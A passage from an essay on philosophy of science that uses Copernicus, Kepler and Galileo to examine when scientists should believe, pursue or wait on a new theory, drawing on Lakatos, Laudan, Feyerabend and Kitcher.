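| The Sun is at rest | No | Yes | No | No |
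| The stars lie on one sphere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few uniform circular motions carry each planet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistakes | | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Copernicus comes out best, but only narrowly, and the result depends on how one divides the claims. If the Earth's two motions count as a single claim, "the Earth moves", Copernicus and Tycho tie with three mistakes each. If "the Sun moves much less than the Earth" replaces "the Sun is at rest", Copernicus makes two mistakes, Tycho five and Ptolemy six. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose the basic claims.

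The size of a mistake is often more informative than the number of mistakes. Copernicus's resting Sun was wrong by at most about 0.01 astronomical units, measured from the solar system's centre of gravity, while Tycho's resting Earth was wrong by about 1. In that sense, Copernicus was about 100 times closer to the truth on the point where they disagreed. Astronomers in 1600 couldn't make this comparison because they didn't know the right answer, so they could only judge how well the evidence supported each claim.

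### What survives a change of theory

The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that successful theories often get the relations between things right even when they are wrong about what the things are. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. In the 1820s Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether and worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. Physicists later gave up the ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields leads to the same equations.

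Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho all needed two circles for Mars with sizes in a ratio of about 1.52, although they disagreed about what the circles were. Newton's table gives 1.524. The ratio stayed nearly the same from theory to theory because each one had to predict the directions to Mars correctly.

Worrall's idea helps explain how Ptolemy could predict so well with a false core. It is less useful for choosing between Copernicus and Tycho, because the distances and relative motions in their theories are the same. Copernicus does better only when the relations include forces. The idea is also hard to apply when judging a new theory. Fresnel's equations and the ratio for Mars are easy to pick out now only because we know which parts later scientists kept.

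## Deciding whether to believe, pursue or wait

An astronomer in 1600 could spend years working on the theory of a moving Earth without believing that the Earth moves. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working out its details and testing it). *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) explains that someone who pursues a theory need not think it true, or even the best explanation available. An astronomer can therefore pursue a theory while undecided about it, or while thinking a rival more probable.

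### What the evidence supported in 1600

By 1600 astronomers had good reason to believe that the planets circle the Sun, but much less reason to believe that the Earth does. No one had observed the yearly shift of the stars that a moving Earth should produce, and there was still no developed physics to explain how the Earth could move.

It was reasonable to suspend judgement about whether the Earth moved, since no instrument could yet detect the effects that would distinguish Copernicus's theory from Tycho's. An almanac maker also lost nothing by waiting, because the Prutenic tables gave the same longitudes whatever he believed.

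The case for pursuing Copernicus's theory depended on how it might improve. It had matched Ptolemy's accuracy after far less work, and its core idea suggested a way to improve it. Copernicus let the other planets speed up and slow down along their orbits but had the Earth move at a constant speed round an off-centre circle. If the Earth is a planet like the others, its speed should vary in the same way, and Kepler later found that it does.

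### Choosing a theory for its promise

A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than an established one. If scientists worked only on the best-tested theories, nobody would develop a new one. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, calls this the problem of innovation, a name he takes from Rachel and Larry Laudan. He also quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who objected to demanding proof of a theory's performance before working on it, since only that work could supply the proof.

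Kuhn thought that the first supporters of a new theory choose it for its promise, sometimes "in defiance of the evidence". The old theory has solved many problems and the new one only a few, so they have to trust that it will solve more. Scientists share standards such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, but Kuhn held that they interpret and weigh them differently. Copernicus's theory gives a simpler explanation of why planets appear to move backward, but it is no simpler to use for calculating where Mars will be on a given date. Two astronomers who both valued simplicity could therefore reasonably choose different theories.

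Lakatos objected that Kuhn's account made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". According to Schindler's *Beyond footnotes*, Kuhn protested that shared values guide the choice between theories even though no rule settles it. That reply doesn't explain how to recognise a promising theory. In *The Plausibility of Research Programs*, Millman (1976) argued that there can be objective reasons for thinking one promising. In his view, Copernicus's theory was no better than Ptolemy's by the usual standards, but some of its features gave the early Copernicans good reason to develop it.

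According to the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein, whom Fischer cites, Copernicus judged that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by rearranging it. He may have been too pessimistic about accuracy, since re-tuning the system could have improved its predictions. But re-tuning would not have explained why the Sun's yearly motion appears in every planet's model.

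### Giving a young theory time

Lakatos wanted firmer standards than Kuhn's, but he didn't want scientists to apply them too early. He wrote that they should treat young research programmes leniently and that there is no "instant rationality". A scientist may even stay with a programme that is doing badly, as long as he does not deceive himself about the risk. Schindler notes that Copernicus's programme did badly for about a hundred years by Lakatos's measure of progress, which is mainly the prediction of new facts.

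The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out the dilemma Feyerabend posed in reply. If scientists and funders abandon every programme that is doing badly, they may end one that would have recovered. But if anyone may continue with such a programme after admitting its failures, Lakatos's standards give no guidance. Lakatos replied that philosophers should appraise theories, not advise scientists. Feyerabend thought this was like a police force that may call people criminals but may never arrest them.

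In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was failing compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next within the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Anyone who had used Urbach's appraisal to decide what to fund would have stopped funding the environmental programme, which soon took the lead.

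According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no answer to the dilemma. One possible answer is that scientists should put less effort into a theory with a poor record, without always abandoning it. They would then need a way to decide how much effort a theory should get.

### Pursuing what solves problems fastest

Laudan proposed that scientists pursue the theory that is currently solving problems fastest, even if its rival has solved more in total. This gives a young theory a chance, because it may be solving problems quickly even if it has solved few so far.

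Speed can mislead because it depends on how many people work on a theory, and even a good theory will solve nothing if nobody works on it. Suppose that in ten years 50 astronomers solve ten problems with the old theory, while two astronomers solve one problem with the new theory. The old theory is ahead by ten to one in total, but the new theory has produced half a solution per person and the old one only a fifth.

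Duerr and Fischer give the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity, which made rapid progress for about a decade after 1915, then stagnated from 1925 to 1955, when most physicists were working on other subjects. By Laudan's rule, physicists in 1940 should not have pursued the theory, yet it revived in the later 1950s.

Counting problems solved per person would remove some of the unfairness, but it would still be a poor guide in the first years. When only two people are working on a theory, one gifted astronomer or one lucky result could double the rate.

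### Reading the observations differently

Feyerabend argued that observations can be biased towards the old theory. In one of his examples, people described a stone dropped from a tower as falling straight down because they assumed that the tower was at rest.

For Feyerabend, this meant that a new theory may need new ways of describing what people see, and new sciences to support those descriptions. The Copernicans needed a different physics of motion to account for the falling stone, and a better understanding of optics to account for the apparent size of the stars. Until such sciences exist, an observation may seem to refute the new theory only because people describe the observation using old assumptions. Feyerabend therefore urged scientists to develop theories that contradict accepted ones, even highly confirmed ones.

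The defender of a hopeless theory could use the same excuse. But Galileo's new description of the falling stone was reasonable because it had support from outside astronomy. Anyone on a ship could check that falling objects share the ship's motion, without first agreeing that the Earth moves.

Feyerabend's advice also leaves open which of the many possible new theories to develop. His slogan "Anything goes" meant that any stricter rule would exclude some of the work that people regard as the best science. That may be true of rules for rejecting theories outright, but an astronomer with ten years to spend still has to choose what to work on.

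### Weighing gains against costs

The American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer build on this idea by comparing what scientists could expect to gain from a theory, such as better predictions and explanations that connect separate facts, with the resources needed to work on it. A theory needs fewer resources if it is simple or uses familiar methods. They do not offer a formula for the comparison, and they accept that competent people can disagree about it.

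Copernicus's theory does well by this standard. If it was right, astronomers stood to gain a new physics as well as better tables. Pursuing it took a trained astronomer only modest effort, because the calculations used the same kind of geometry as Ptolemy's.

In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa instead ask whether a research project breaks the norms for asking and answering questions. Duerr and Fischer object that this gives little help in choosing between two flawed projects.

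A theory is also more worth pursuing if a feasible experiment can test it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that the available experiments strongly determine which models are worth pursuing. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, judges experiments themselves by how much scientists would learn, how likely the experiment is to succeed and whether they can carry it out. The best experiments are informative whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a lot from the search for the Higgs particle, whether they found it or ruled it out.

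Finding stellar parallax would have strongly supported Copernicus, but failing to find it could be explained by placing the stars farther away. A commenter on *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasted this with dropping a ball from a tower. If the Earth turns, the ball must drift east by a definite amount that doesn't depend on any unknown distance. From the top of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the drift should be a little over 6 mm. A precise measurement would therefore have counted strongly for or against the Earth's rotation. But it was impractical in 1600, since even in 1791 Guglielmini had great difficulty measuring the drift from a much higher tower.

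### Dividing the effort

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the best choice for a whole scientific community can differ from the best choice for one scientist, because a community can divide its effort between theories.

Suppose that 100 people can work on two approaches to a problem and that at most one approach can succeed. If *n* people work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.8(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for the likelier one and 0.2(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for the other. With unlimited workers, these chances would get close to 0.8 and 0.2. Each chance rises quickly at first and then levels off, because later workers increasingly repeat what others are doing.

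If all 100 people join the likelier approach, the last one raises its chance of success by only about 0.03 percentage points. The first person to work on the other approach would add about 1 point, some 35 times as much. The community should therefore keep moving people across until one more person would add the same to either approach. If *n* people work on the likelier one, that happens when

0.8 e^(−*n*/20) = 0.2 e^(−(100 − *n*)/20),

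which gives *n* = 50 + 10 ln 4, or about 64.

| People on the likelier approach | People on the other | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 93 | 7 | 85.1% |
| 80 | 20 | 91.2% |
| 64 | 36 | 93.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 91.8% |

The unlikely approach should get more than a third of the effort, although it would be a quarter as likely to succeed as the other if both got equal effort. Even if the chances were 0.99 and 0.01, four people should work on the unlikely one.

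If everyone joins the approach that seems more likely to succeed, the community is in the first row. Kitcher pointed out that less noble motives can help. Suppose each person wants credit for the discovery, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get it. A few people will then choose the unlikely approach because it is less crowded. With these numbers, seven people choose it, which raises the chance of success from 79.5% to 85.1%. Kuhn saw a similar benefit in scientists' different judgements, since they spread the risk.

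The result depends on the size of the community and on the two approaches being separate. With about 28 people or fewer, everyone should work on the likelier approach, because extra workers there are still useful. Around 1600 the approaches were not separate, because a better orbit for Mars would have improved Tycho's theory as well as Copernicus's. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that if Tycho had found that Mars moves on an ellipse, people would have counted it as a success for his system.

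Nobody in 1600 could have supplied the numbers for such a calculation. But it offers a way out of Feyerabend's dilemma, because a community can respond to a poor appraisal of a theory by moving some people to another one instead of forbidding anyone to continue.

### Were the early Copernicans lucky?

Kepler and Galileo not only pursued Copernicus's theory but also believed it before 1600, when neither had yet made his great discoveries in astronomy. Philosophers call a true belief lucky if the believer's evidence did not justify it.

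Duhem wrote in 1908 that logic was on the side of Osiander, Bellarmine and Pope Urban VIII. Andreas Osiander had added an unsigned preface to *De revolutionibus* saying that its hypotheses need not be true, and Cardinal Bellarmine had advised Galileo's side to treat the Earth's motion as a mathematical device. Kuhn argued in 1957 that each of Copernicus's arguments cited something that Ptolemy's system could also explain. In his view, the new system's greater harmony could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup" of astronomers, who fortunately followed their taste. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro called the early Copernicans "right for the wrong reasons". Graney adds that the scientific objections to a moving Earth were still strong decades later.

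On the other side, Swerdlow wrote in 2004 that Copernicus had "very good reasons and quite a lot of them". Lakatos and Zahar held that Kepler and Galileo had good objective reasons, and Crupi agrees in his chapter for Frigg and colleagues. Their case depends on the known facts that follow from Copernicus's core idea without special adjustment.

The fact that both systems explained the same observations doesn't show that the Copernicans were merely lucky to be right. Auxiliary assumptions can make a rival to any theory fit the known facts, so if such a rival were enough to rule out justified belief, nobody would ever be justified in believing a scientific theory. Those who say the Copernicans were lucky must also claim that nothing else favoured the theory, and the planets' link with the Sun is evidence against that.

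Some Copernicans also had bad reasons. Galileo told Kepler in a 1597 letter that the theory had let him find the causes of many natural effects. Kepler suspected that he meant the tides, which Galileo later wrongly presented as proof of the Earth's motion. Kepler gave the Sun a mystical importance. But a bad argument does not weaken a good one that the same person accepts, such as Kepler's point that the theory connects the phenomena to one another. In 1614 Galileo listed his telescopic discoveries but also mentioned Copernicus's "own other reasons", and Crupi thinks he meant the same kind of connection.

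These reasons did little to favour Copernicus over Tycho, so the luck thesis is more convincing about the Earth's motion. That does not make Kepler's decision to work on the theory lucky, because he could have justified it even if the Earth had turned out to be at rest.

### The puzzle of Aristarchus

If the planets' motions gave Copernicus such good support, Greek astronomers should have accepted a central Sun eighteen centuries earlier. Crupi turns this into an argument against his own position. It has seven premises, which cannot all be true:

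1. The known facts about the planets made Copernicus's theory better than Ptolemy's.
2. Other things being equal, scientists accept the theory that the evidence makes better.
3. Astronomers already knew those facts in the time of Aristarchus, in the third century BC.
4. The Earth-centred theory of that time was no better than Ptolemy's.
5. Other things were equal in Aristarchus's case.
6. His theory was essentially the same as Copernicus's.
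7. Astronomers of his time did not accept it.

Carman rejects the sixth premise because he thinks only the Earth circled the Sun in Aristarchus's theory. Crupi prefers to reject the seventh, following Russo. In Russo's account, Archimedes and Eratosthenes took the theory seriously, and Seleucus and Hipparchus developed it in the second century BC. Astronomy then declined for a long time and the work disappeared.

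Almost no direct evidence survives, because the only astronomical treatises left from the period between Aristarchus and Hipparchus are one minor work by each. Russo therefore looks for traces in later Roman authors who were not astronomers. His best passage comes from Seneca, who wrote in the first century AD that some people think the planets never stop or turn back but only appear to, just as ships under full sail can seem to stand still.

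The passage does sound like Copernicus's explanation, because in Ptolemy's system a planet really does move backward relative to the Earth for a while. But Seneca does not mention a moving Earth, and his comparison does not require a moving observer, since a ship sailing straight away from someone on the shore also seems to stand still. Even if Seneca's source described a moving Earth, this would show that the idea had survived, not that leading astronomers had accepted it. Russo also cites Cicero and Pliny, who say that the planets, whose name means "wanderers", do not really wander, but anyone who believed in regular motions round the Earth could have said the same.

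Russo's answer also raises the question of why Ptolemy didn't adopt a Sun-centred theory if Hipparchus had developed one. Russo replies that Ptolemy had to rebuild astronomy after the long interruption and lacked some of the most advanced earlier work. This is possible, but it uses one set of lost books to explain the effects of another.

The first and fifth premises are easier to question. The facts about the planets favoured a central Sun, but other evidence counted against it. Greek astronomers saw no yearly shift in the stars, and Archimedes reports that Aristarchus had to make the sphere of the stars enormously large. Ptolemy later objected that birds and clouds would be left behind if the Earth turned. Crupi thinks rejecting the fifth premise would require massive interference from outside science, but these objections came from within science. An astronomer could have accepted that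 Aristarchus's theory explained the planets better and still thought it false.

This solution is a problem for those who defend the early Copernicans, because the same objections still applied in 1543, so the facts about the planets could not have settled the question by themselves. It also does not explain why nobody in antiquity seems to have pursued the theory far enough to produce tables. There may have been too few astronomers. In the calculation with two approaches, a community of 20 should assign everyone to the more likely one.

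### Judging without hindsight

*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* considers whether its readers would have accepted that the Earth circles the Sun if they had lived at the time and known only the arguments then available. It concludes that most of them probably would not have, and offers a few tentative suggestions about what habits of thought would have led someone to accept it.

One useful habit is to be careful with the word "seems". The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe once told Ludwig Wittgenstein that people used to think the Sun went round the Earth because it looked that way. He asked how it would have looked if the Earth had been turning. It would have looked the same, so the appearance was no evidence for either view.

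Another suggestion is to check whether an "absurd" consequence is really impossible. Tycho was right that the stars must either be at rest relative to the Earth or be extremely far away, but he rejected the second possibility too quickly. The essay admits it has no general rule for telling which surprising consequences to accept. It also defends scientists who trust a theory over some of the data, comparing them to researchers who kept working on neural networks for decades before getting striking results.

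Commenters corrected several factual errors in the essay. It states that seventeenth-century astronomers failed to see the changes in the apparent size of Venus that Copernicus's theory predicts, but Galileo saw them in 1610. It also treats the tower argument as almost unanswerable before Newton, although Galileo had answered the main part of it. Both mistakes make the case for a stationary Earth look stronger than it was. The author replied that he had deliberately overemphasised that case to balance what schools teach, and that he thought a central Sun was the more plausible view even then.

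The commenters disagreed about the story's lesson. One thought the Copernicans were lucky, like followers of an intellectual fashion that happened to be right. In this commenter's view, Ptolemy's theory was more physically plausible and Copernicus's more mathematically elegant, so people at the time should have kept an open mind about both. The author answered that he would believe in luck only as a last resort, and that the outcome was a reason to give mathematical elegance more weight. The commenter agreed that it was some evidence for elegance, but pointed out that any good rule of thumb will sometimes beat another. The germ theory of disease, for example, was right even though it inelegantly added a new cause to several that doctors already had good evidence for.

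Another reader suggested that a sensible person would have given each theory a probability between 10% and 50%. The author disagreed, because he wanted to know what Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo had done right. But such a cautious person could still have chosen to work on the theory that the Earth moves, and would not have needed to explain away the lack of any observed shift in the stars.

Another comment warned of selection bias. Histories of science cover stubborn thinkers whose theories succeeded but omit most of those whose theories failed. If 100 people stubbornly defend unlikely ideas and five turn out to be right, a historian who studies only those five will conclude that stubbornness works. It is hard to draw a lesson even from one person, such as René Descartes. His philosophical system led him to conclude correctly that the Earth orbits the Sun, but also to claim wrongly that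 whirlpools of invisible fluid carry the planets round.

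## Watching what happens as each theory is developed

Someone undecided between two theories can watch how each one changes. Both will meet observations that do not fit, and their defenders will have to change something. Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by what such changes achieve. It is progressive if each change predicts something new, which neither the earlier version nor a rival theory led people to expect, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its changes only account for facts already known, or if its new predictions keep failing.

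The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of his examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out a comet's orbit from part of its path, and the comet came back as he had predicted. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they explained it afterwards. A programme can make progress even if every version of it fails some test, so failed tests alone do not show whether it is making progress.

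To use the test, a judge should keep a dated record of each change to a theory, the reason for it, what it newly predicted, how the prediction turned out and which errors remained. The judge should also note whether the rival theory's followers could have made the same change with as good a reason. Lakatos's definition doesn't include this comparison, and without it a theory may get credit because a better astronomer worked on it.

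Letters and notebooks are safer evidence of how a theory developed than a scientist's own later account. Kepler wrote his book on Mars, *Astronomia Nova* (1609), as if it followed his research in order, including the false starts. But according to *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of lecture notes from Tufts University, the historian James Voelkel found from the manuscripts that Kepler had reached his conclusions by a different route.

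### Kepler's work on Mars

Copernicus had measured the planets' orbits from the mean Sun, which in his theory is the empty centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler's first change, in 1596, was to measure them from the Sun itself, because he thought that the Sun moved the planets and that an empty point could not. He went to work for Tycho in Prague in 1600. After Tycho died the next year, Kepler spent four years fitting an orbit to Tycho's observations of Mars.

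Tycho objected that calculations using the mean Sun already agreed well with the observations. Kepler answered that this agreement came from observations near opposition, when the choice between the mean Sun and the true Sun hardly matters. At other times, the choice could shift the predicted position of Mars by more than a degree.

The change helped most with latitudes, where the Copernican tables had been weak. Copernicus had made the planes of the planets' orbits rock in time with the Earth's motion. Kepler found that the plane of Mars's orbit passes through the Sun and keeps a constant tilt of about 1°50′. His calculated latitudes for 12 oppositions were mostly within about 5 arcminutes of the observed ones. One was off by 13 arcminutes, largely because he made an arithmetic mistake.

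For the longitudes, Kepler tried a circle with an equant. Ptolemy had put the circle's centre halfway between the equant and the body at rest, but Kepler worked out its position from the observations. He fitted the model to four oppositions by trial and error, in 70 rounds of calculation. It then matched eight other oppositions with an average error of about 50 arcseconds and a largest error of 2′12″.

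Yet the model got the distances wrong. It put the circle's centre a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant, but when Kepler triangulated Mars's distance from the Sun, he found that the centre had to be about halfway after all. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) explains that a circle with an equant cannot get both directions and distances right. Good directions need the centre to divide the line from the Sun to the equant 5 to 3, while correct distances at the nearest and farthest points need it to divide the line equally. For Mars, the 5-to-3 division makes those two distances wrong by about 2.3% of the circle's radius.

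When Kepler moved the centre to the halfway point, the predicted longitudes were off by up to 8 arcminutes. Ptolemy had not claimed that his observations were accurate to better than 10 arcminutes, as Kepler remarked in a passage quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery. With observations like Ptolemy's, Kepler would have had no reason to go on. Tycho's were accurate to a few arcminutes, so Kepler concluded that the orbit was not a circle, that there was no equant, or both.

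### Treating the Earth as a planet

To use his triangles, Kepler also needed accurate positions for the Earth. Copernicus had assumed that the Earth moved at a constant speed, but Kepler expected its speed to vary like the other planets'. Tycho, who also assumed a constant speed, had put the centre of the Sun's yearly circle about 0.036 of the circle's radius from the Earth. If the Earth moves instead of the Sun, this is the distance from the Sun to the centre of the Earth's orbit. If real changes in the Earth's speed caused part of the Sun's uneven motion in the sky, the distance would be only half as large, 0.018.

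He tested this with observations of Mars made 687 days apart. In that time Mars returns to the same point in its orbit while the Earth ends up somewhere else, so Mars serves as a fixed landmark for plotting the Earth's path. The result supported the smaller figure.

Astronomers had missed the error because it hardly affects the Sun's direction. It changes the Earth's distance from the Sun by up to 0.018 units. This doesn't affect where Mars appears at opposition, but it can shift Mars's apparent position by about 1.2° some weeks before or after.

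The new orbit could also be tested without observing Mars. The Sun's apparent width is about 32 arcminutes, and it should vary over the year by about 1.2 arcminutes on Kepler's figure and 2.3 on the old one. Giovanni Domenico Cassini measured the Sun's image on the floor of the church of San Petronio in Bologna in the 1650s, and his results favoured Kepler. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) quotes the astronomer John Flamsteed as writing that the Sun's eccentricity "is bisected as the Copernicans affirme".

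### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler gave up the equant first. He reasoned that if the Sun pushes the planets round, it should push a distant planet more weakly, and this led him to the area law. He still kept the circular orbit, but with the new law it was wrong by about 8 arcminutes. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell recounts that Kepler then tried an ellipse, which was wrong by about as much in the opposite direction. The correct orbit was an ellipse between that one and the circle.

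| Kepler's change | What suggested it | Could a rival have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring from the Sun itself | The idea that the Sun moves the planets | A follower of Tycho could, for the same reason |
| Uneven speed for the Earth | The Earth is a planet like the others | Both could give the Sun an uneven speed, but with less reason |
| Area law | The Sun's push weakens with distance | A follower of Tycho could for the five planets, but the Sun's own path needed another cause |
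| Ellipse | Tycho's observations | Both could copy it; Ptolemy's followers had no way to find the distances |

Only the second change came directly from the claim that the Earth moves. Ptolemy's followers counted the Sun among the planets, so they could have argued by analogy that it needed an equant. But they would then have had to alter the yearly circle in every planet's model, while Kepler changed one orbit and improved the predictions for all five planets.

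The triangulation assumed only that the planets circle the Sun, which Tycho accepted. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) points out that Kepler knew all his improvements would work in Tycho's system and even in Ptolemy's. Better predictions therefore could not prove that the Earth moves. By Lakatos's standard, though, a follower of Tycho who copied the ellipse would only be catching up with Kepler.

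### The Rudolphine tables

Kepler did not finish working out the motions of the other planets and the Moon until about 1619. He completed his Rudolphine tables by 1623 and published them in 1627. The Prutenic tables had misplaced Mars by almost 5° in 1593 and almost 4° in 1608. Tufts University estimates that Kepler's tables made predicted planetary positions ten to a hundred times more accurate, while the historian Nicholas Kollerstrom, citing Gingerich, estimates about ten times. Some errors of a few arcminutes remained because Tycho had placed the Sun much too near the Earth and corrected his observations for that distance.

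Kepler had far better observations than Copernicus as well as new orbits, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the orbits. A fairer comparison is with Christen Longomontanus, once Tycho's chief assistant, who had also used Tycho's observations to make tables, but with the planets circling the Sun and the Sun circling the Earth.

Kepler had announced that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi watched for it in Paris. He projected an image of the Sun, about 20 cm wide, onto a screen in a dark room. According to Timberlake (2019), in *Observing Transits of Mercury from 1631 to Now*, astronomers expected Mercury to look about a tenth as wide as the Sun, but it was closer to a hundredth. Gassendi at first took the dot for a sunspot, then saw that it moved much too fast.

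Smith (2014), in *Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury*, gives these errors in the predicted longitude:

| Author of the tables | Arrangement | Error for Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | Earth moves, ellipses | 13′ |
| Philips van Lansbergen | Earth moves, circles | More than 1° |
| Longomontanus | Earth at the centre, circles | More than 4° |

The figure for Kepler may understate his error. Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* reports that the transit came nearly five hours before the time he had predicted. Mercury crossed the Sun at about 6 arcminutes an hour, which would make the error almost half a degree. Even with an error that large, his prediction was at least twice as accurate as Lansbergen's and eight times as accurate as Longomontanus's.

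Lansbergen's result shows that the Copernican core was not enough for an accurate prediction, since he too believed that the Earth moves. Kepler's changes made much of the difference. Smith says that after Gassendi published his observation, nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse, though most replaced the area law with an equant at the ellipse's empty focus. One transit tested Mercury's direction at only a single time, so it was weak evidence for the exact shape of an orbit, but better evidence that Kepler's methods worked for a planet other than Mars.

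Kepler also announced that after the Venus transit of December 1631 there would not be another until 1761, but Jeremiah Horrocks saw one in 1639. This counts against Kepler's announcement but not his theory, because his own tables implied the 1639 transit (Gingerich 2005, *Credentialing Kepler*). Kepler had prepared his daily positions only up to 1636.

### The phases of Venus

In 1610 the telescope made a different kind of test possible. Venus shines by reflected sunlight, so its shape in a telescope depends on where it is relative to the Sun and the Earth. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus is always nearer to us than the Sun, so we should never see more than half of its disc lit. If Venus circles the Sun, it should look small and nearly full on the far side of the Sun, then grow into a large thin crescent as it moves to the near side.

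On 5 December 1610 Benedetto Castelli, a former pupil of Galileo's, wrote to him that the telescope ought to show the phases of Venus and so confirm Copernicus. Six days later Galileo announced that he had seen them, and on 30 December he described observations going back about three months. Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo, Ignoramus*, suspects that Galileo took the idea from Castelli and made up the earlier observations.

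To show that this was possible, Blåsjö painted half of a white lamp black and photographed it in a car park. He moved the lamp and the camera in circles around a point that stood for the Sun, each at constant speed, with the lamp 4.34 metres from the point and the camera 6 metres from it. The pictures came very close to the true appearances. Plain circles of the right relative size are therefore enough to predict the whole sequence, without equants or small epicycles, though this doesn't show that Galileo cheated.

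The phases of Venus that Galileo saw refuted Ptolemy's account of where Venus moves. Ptolemy's followers could keep the Earth at rest by making Venus circle the Sun, but they would only be changing the theory to fit what he had already seen. Tycho's theory had implied the same phases since 1588, so they gave Copernicus no advantage over it. They also didn't show whether Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun.

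### How long to wait

| Year | Event | Years since *De revolutionibus* |
|---|---|---|
| 1543 | *De revolutionibus* | 0 |
| 1596 | Kepler measures from the Sun itself | 53 |
| 1609 | Ellipse and area law for Mars | 66 |
| 1610 | Phases of Venus | 67 |
| 1627 | Rudolphine tables | 84 |
| 1631 | Transit of Mercury | 88 |

Bradley's evidence that the Earth moves came in 1729, and Bessel's measurement of stellar parallax came in 1838. Someone who allowed Copernicus's programme fifty years to produce a new prediction that was confirmed would have given up on it in 1593, shortly before Kepler published his first book.

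Lakatos set no time limit, so the defenders of a failing programme can always ask for more time, provided they admit its failures. His reply to Feyerabend, that he was appraising theories, not advising scientists, does not remove this difficulty.

Lakatos was right not to set a deadline, but an appraisal is of little use unless it affects what people believe. Bayes' theorem shows how it can do so gradually. Suppose that in any decade a true core has a 20% chance of producing a successful new prediction, and a false one a 5% chance. Each decade without a success then multiplies the odds that the core is true by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. After six such decades the odds have fallen to 36% of what they were, and after twenty to about 3%. A single success multiplies the odds by four, so one coming after six decades without any would raise them above their starting level.

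These chances are invented, and they depend on whether anyone is able to succeed. If few people are working on the theory, or their instruments are too poor, the chances might be only 2% and 0.5%. Six decades without a success then lower the odds by just 9%. This is closer to the situation before Tycho's observations, when nobody could have learned anything from an error of 8 arcminutes. Defenders can therefore reasonably ask for more time if they can say what is missing and what they expect to find once they have it. If they have had the people and the instruments and still haven't succeeded, the same wait should lower the odds much more.

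Kepler himself made the reasonable kind of request. According to *A Kepler's Note on Secular Inequalities* (Giorgilli, 2014), he compared his tables with observations made between 1461 and 1514 and found that the tables put Saturn about 43 arcminutes behind its recorded places and Jupiter about 18 ahead. He admitted in the preface to the tables that some slow correction was needed, and wrote that determining it would take many centuries of observations. In an unpublished note he proposed that the correction should be periodic. Laplace showed in 1785 that it was, and that it is needed because Jupiter and Saturn pull on each other.

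## Trying the procedure on other theories, right, wrong and undecided

People remember Copernicus because he turned out to be right that the Earth moves. In most well-known cases where a new theory at first did worse than its rival, the new theory also turned out to be right, so we can't use these cases to judge how often such theories succeed.

Suppose that 1,000 new theories at first fit the observations worse than their established rivals, and that 20 of them later prove nearer the truth. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the 980 failures, 60% of the theories readers know about will be successes, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

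Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, makes the same complaint about principles that physicists draw from past successes. He says the failures are less familiar because the victors write the history. He also describes a 1988 project that checked philosophers' rules about theory choice against sixteen episodes, from Copernicus to particle physics. He considers the choice of episodes rather arbitrary and thinks a different choice would have led to different conclusions.

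Retelling can distort a case too. *The tragedy of the canon* (Bolinska and Martin, 2021) discusses a favourite example from optics. Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a French prize announced in 1817. Siméon Poisson, a judge who believed that light consists of particles, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Another judge looked for the spot and found it, and in the usual telling this decided the matter. But John Worrall went through the records and found that Fresnel's treatment of a familiar effect, light passing a straight edge, had impressed the judges more than the spot did. The committee members who believed in particles kept their view for some time.

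Bolinska and Martin conclude that we can learn about evidence from a case only if its outcome depended on the evidence. To test the procedure, we also need at least one theory that failed and one that is still in dispute.

### Clairaut and the Moon's apogee

The Moon's distance from the Earth varies over the month, and the point where it is farthest away, the apogee, moves slowly forward through the zodiac. *Simple calculation of the Moon apsides motion* (2023) gives the rate as 40°41′ a year, or a full circuit every 8.85 years. In Newton's theory the Sun causes this motion, because on average it slightly weakens the Earth's pull on the Moon.

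Newton's published calculation gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's apogee moves (Nauenberg 2015, *The Reception of Newton's Principia*). In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut got much the same result. He calculated that the apogee should take about 19 years to go round, but it takes a little less than nine. Nobody could close this gap by adjusting a parameter, because the lengths of the month and the year almost completely determine the answer.

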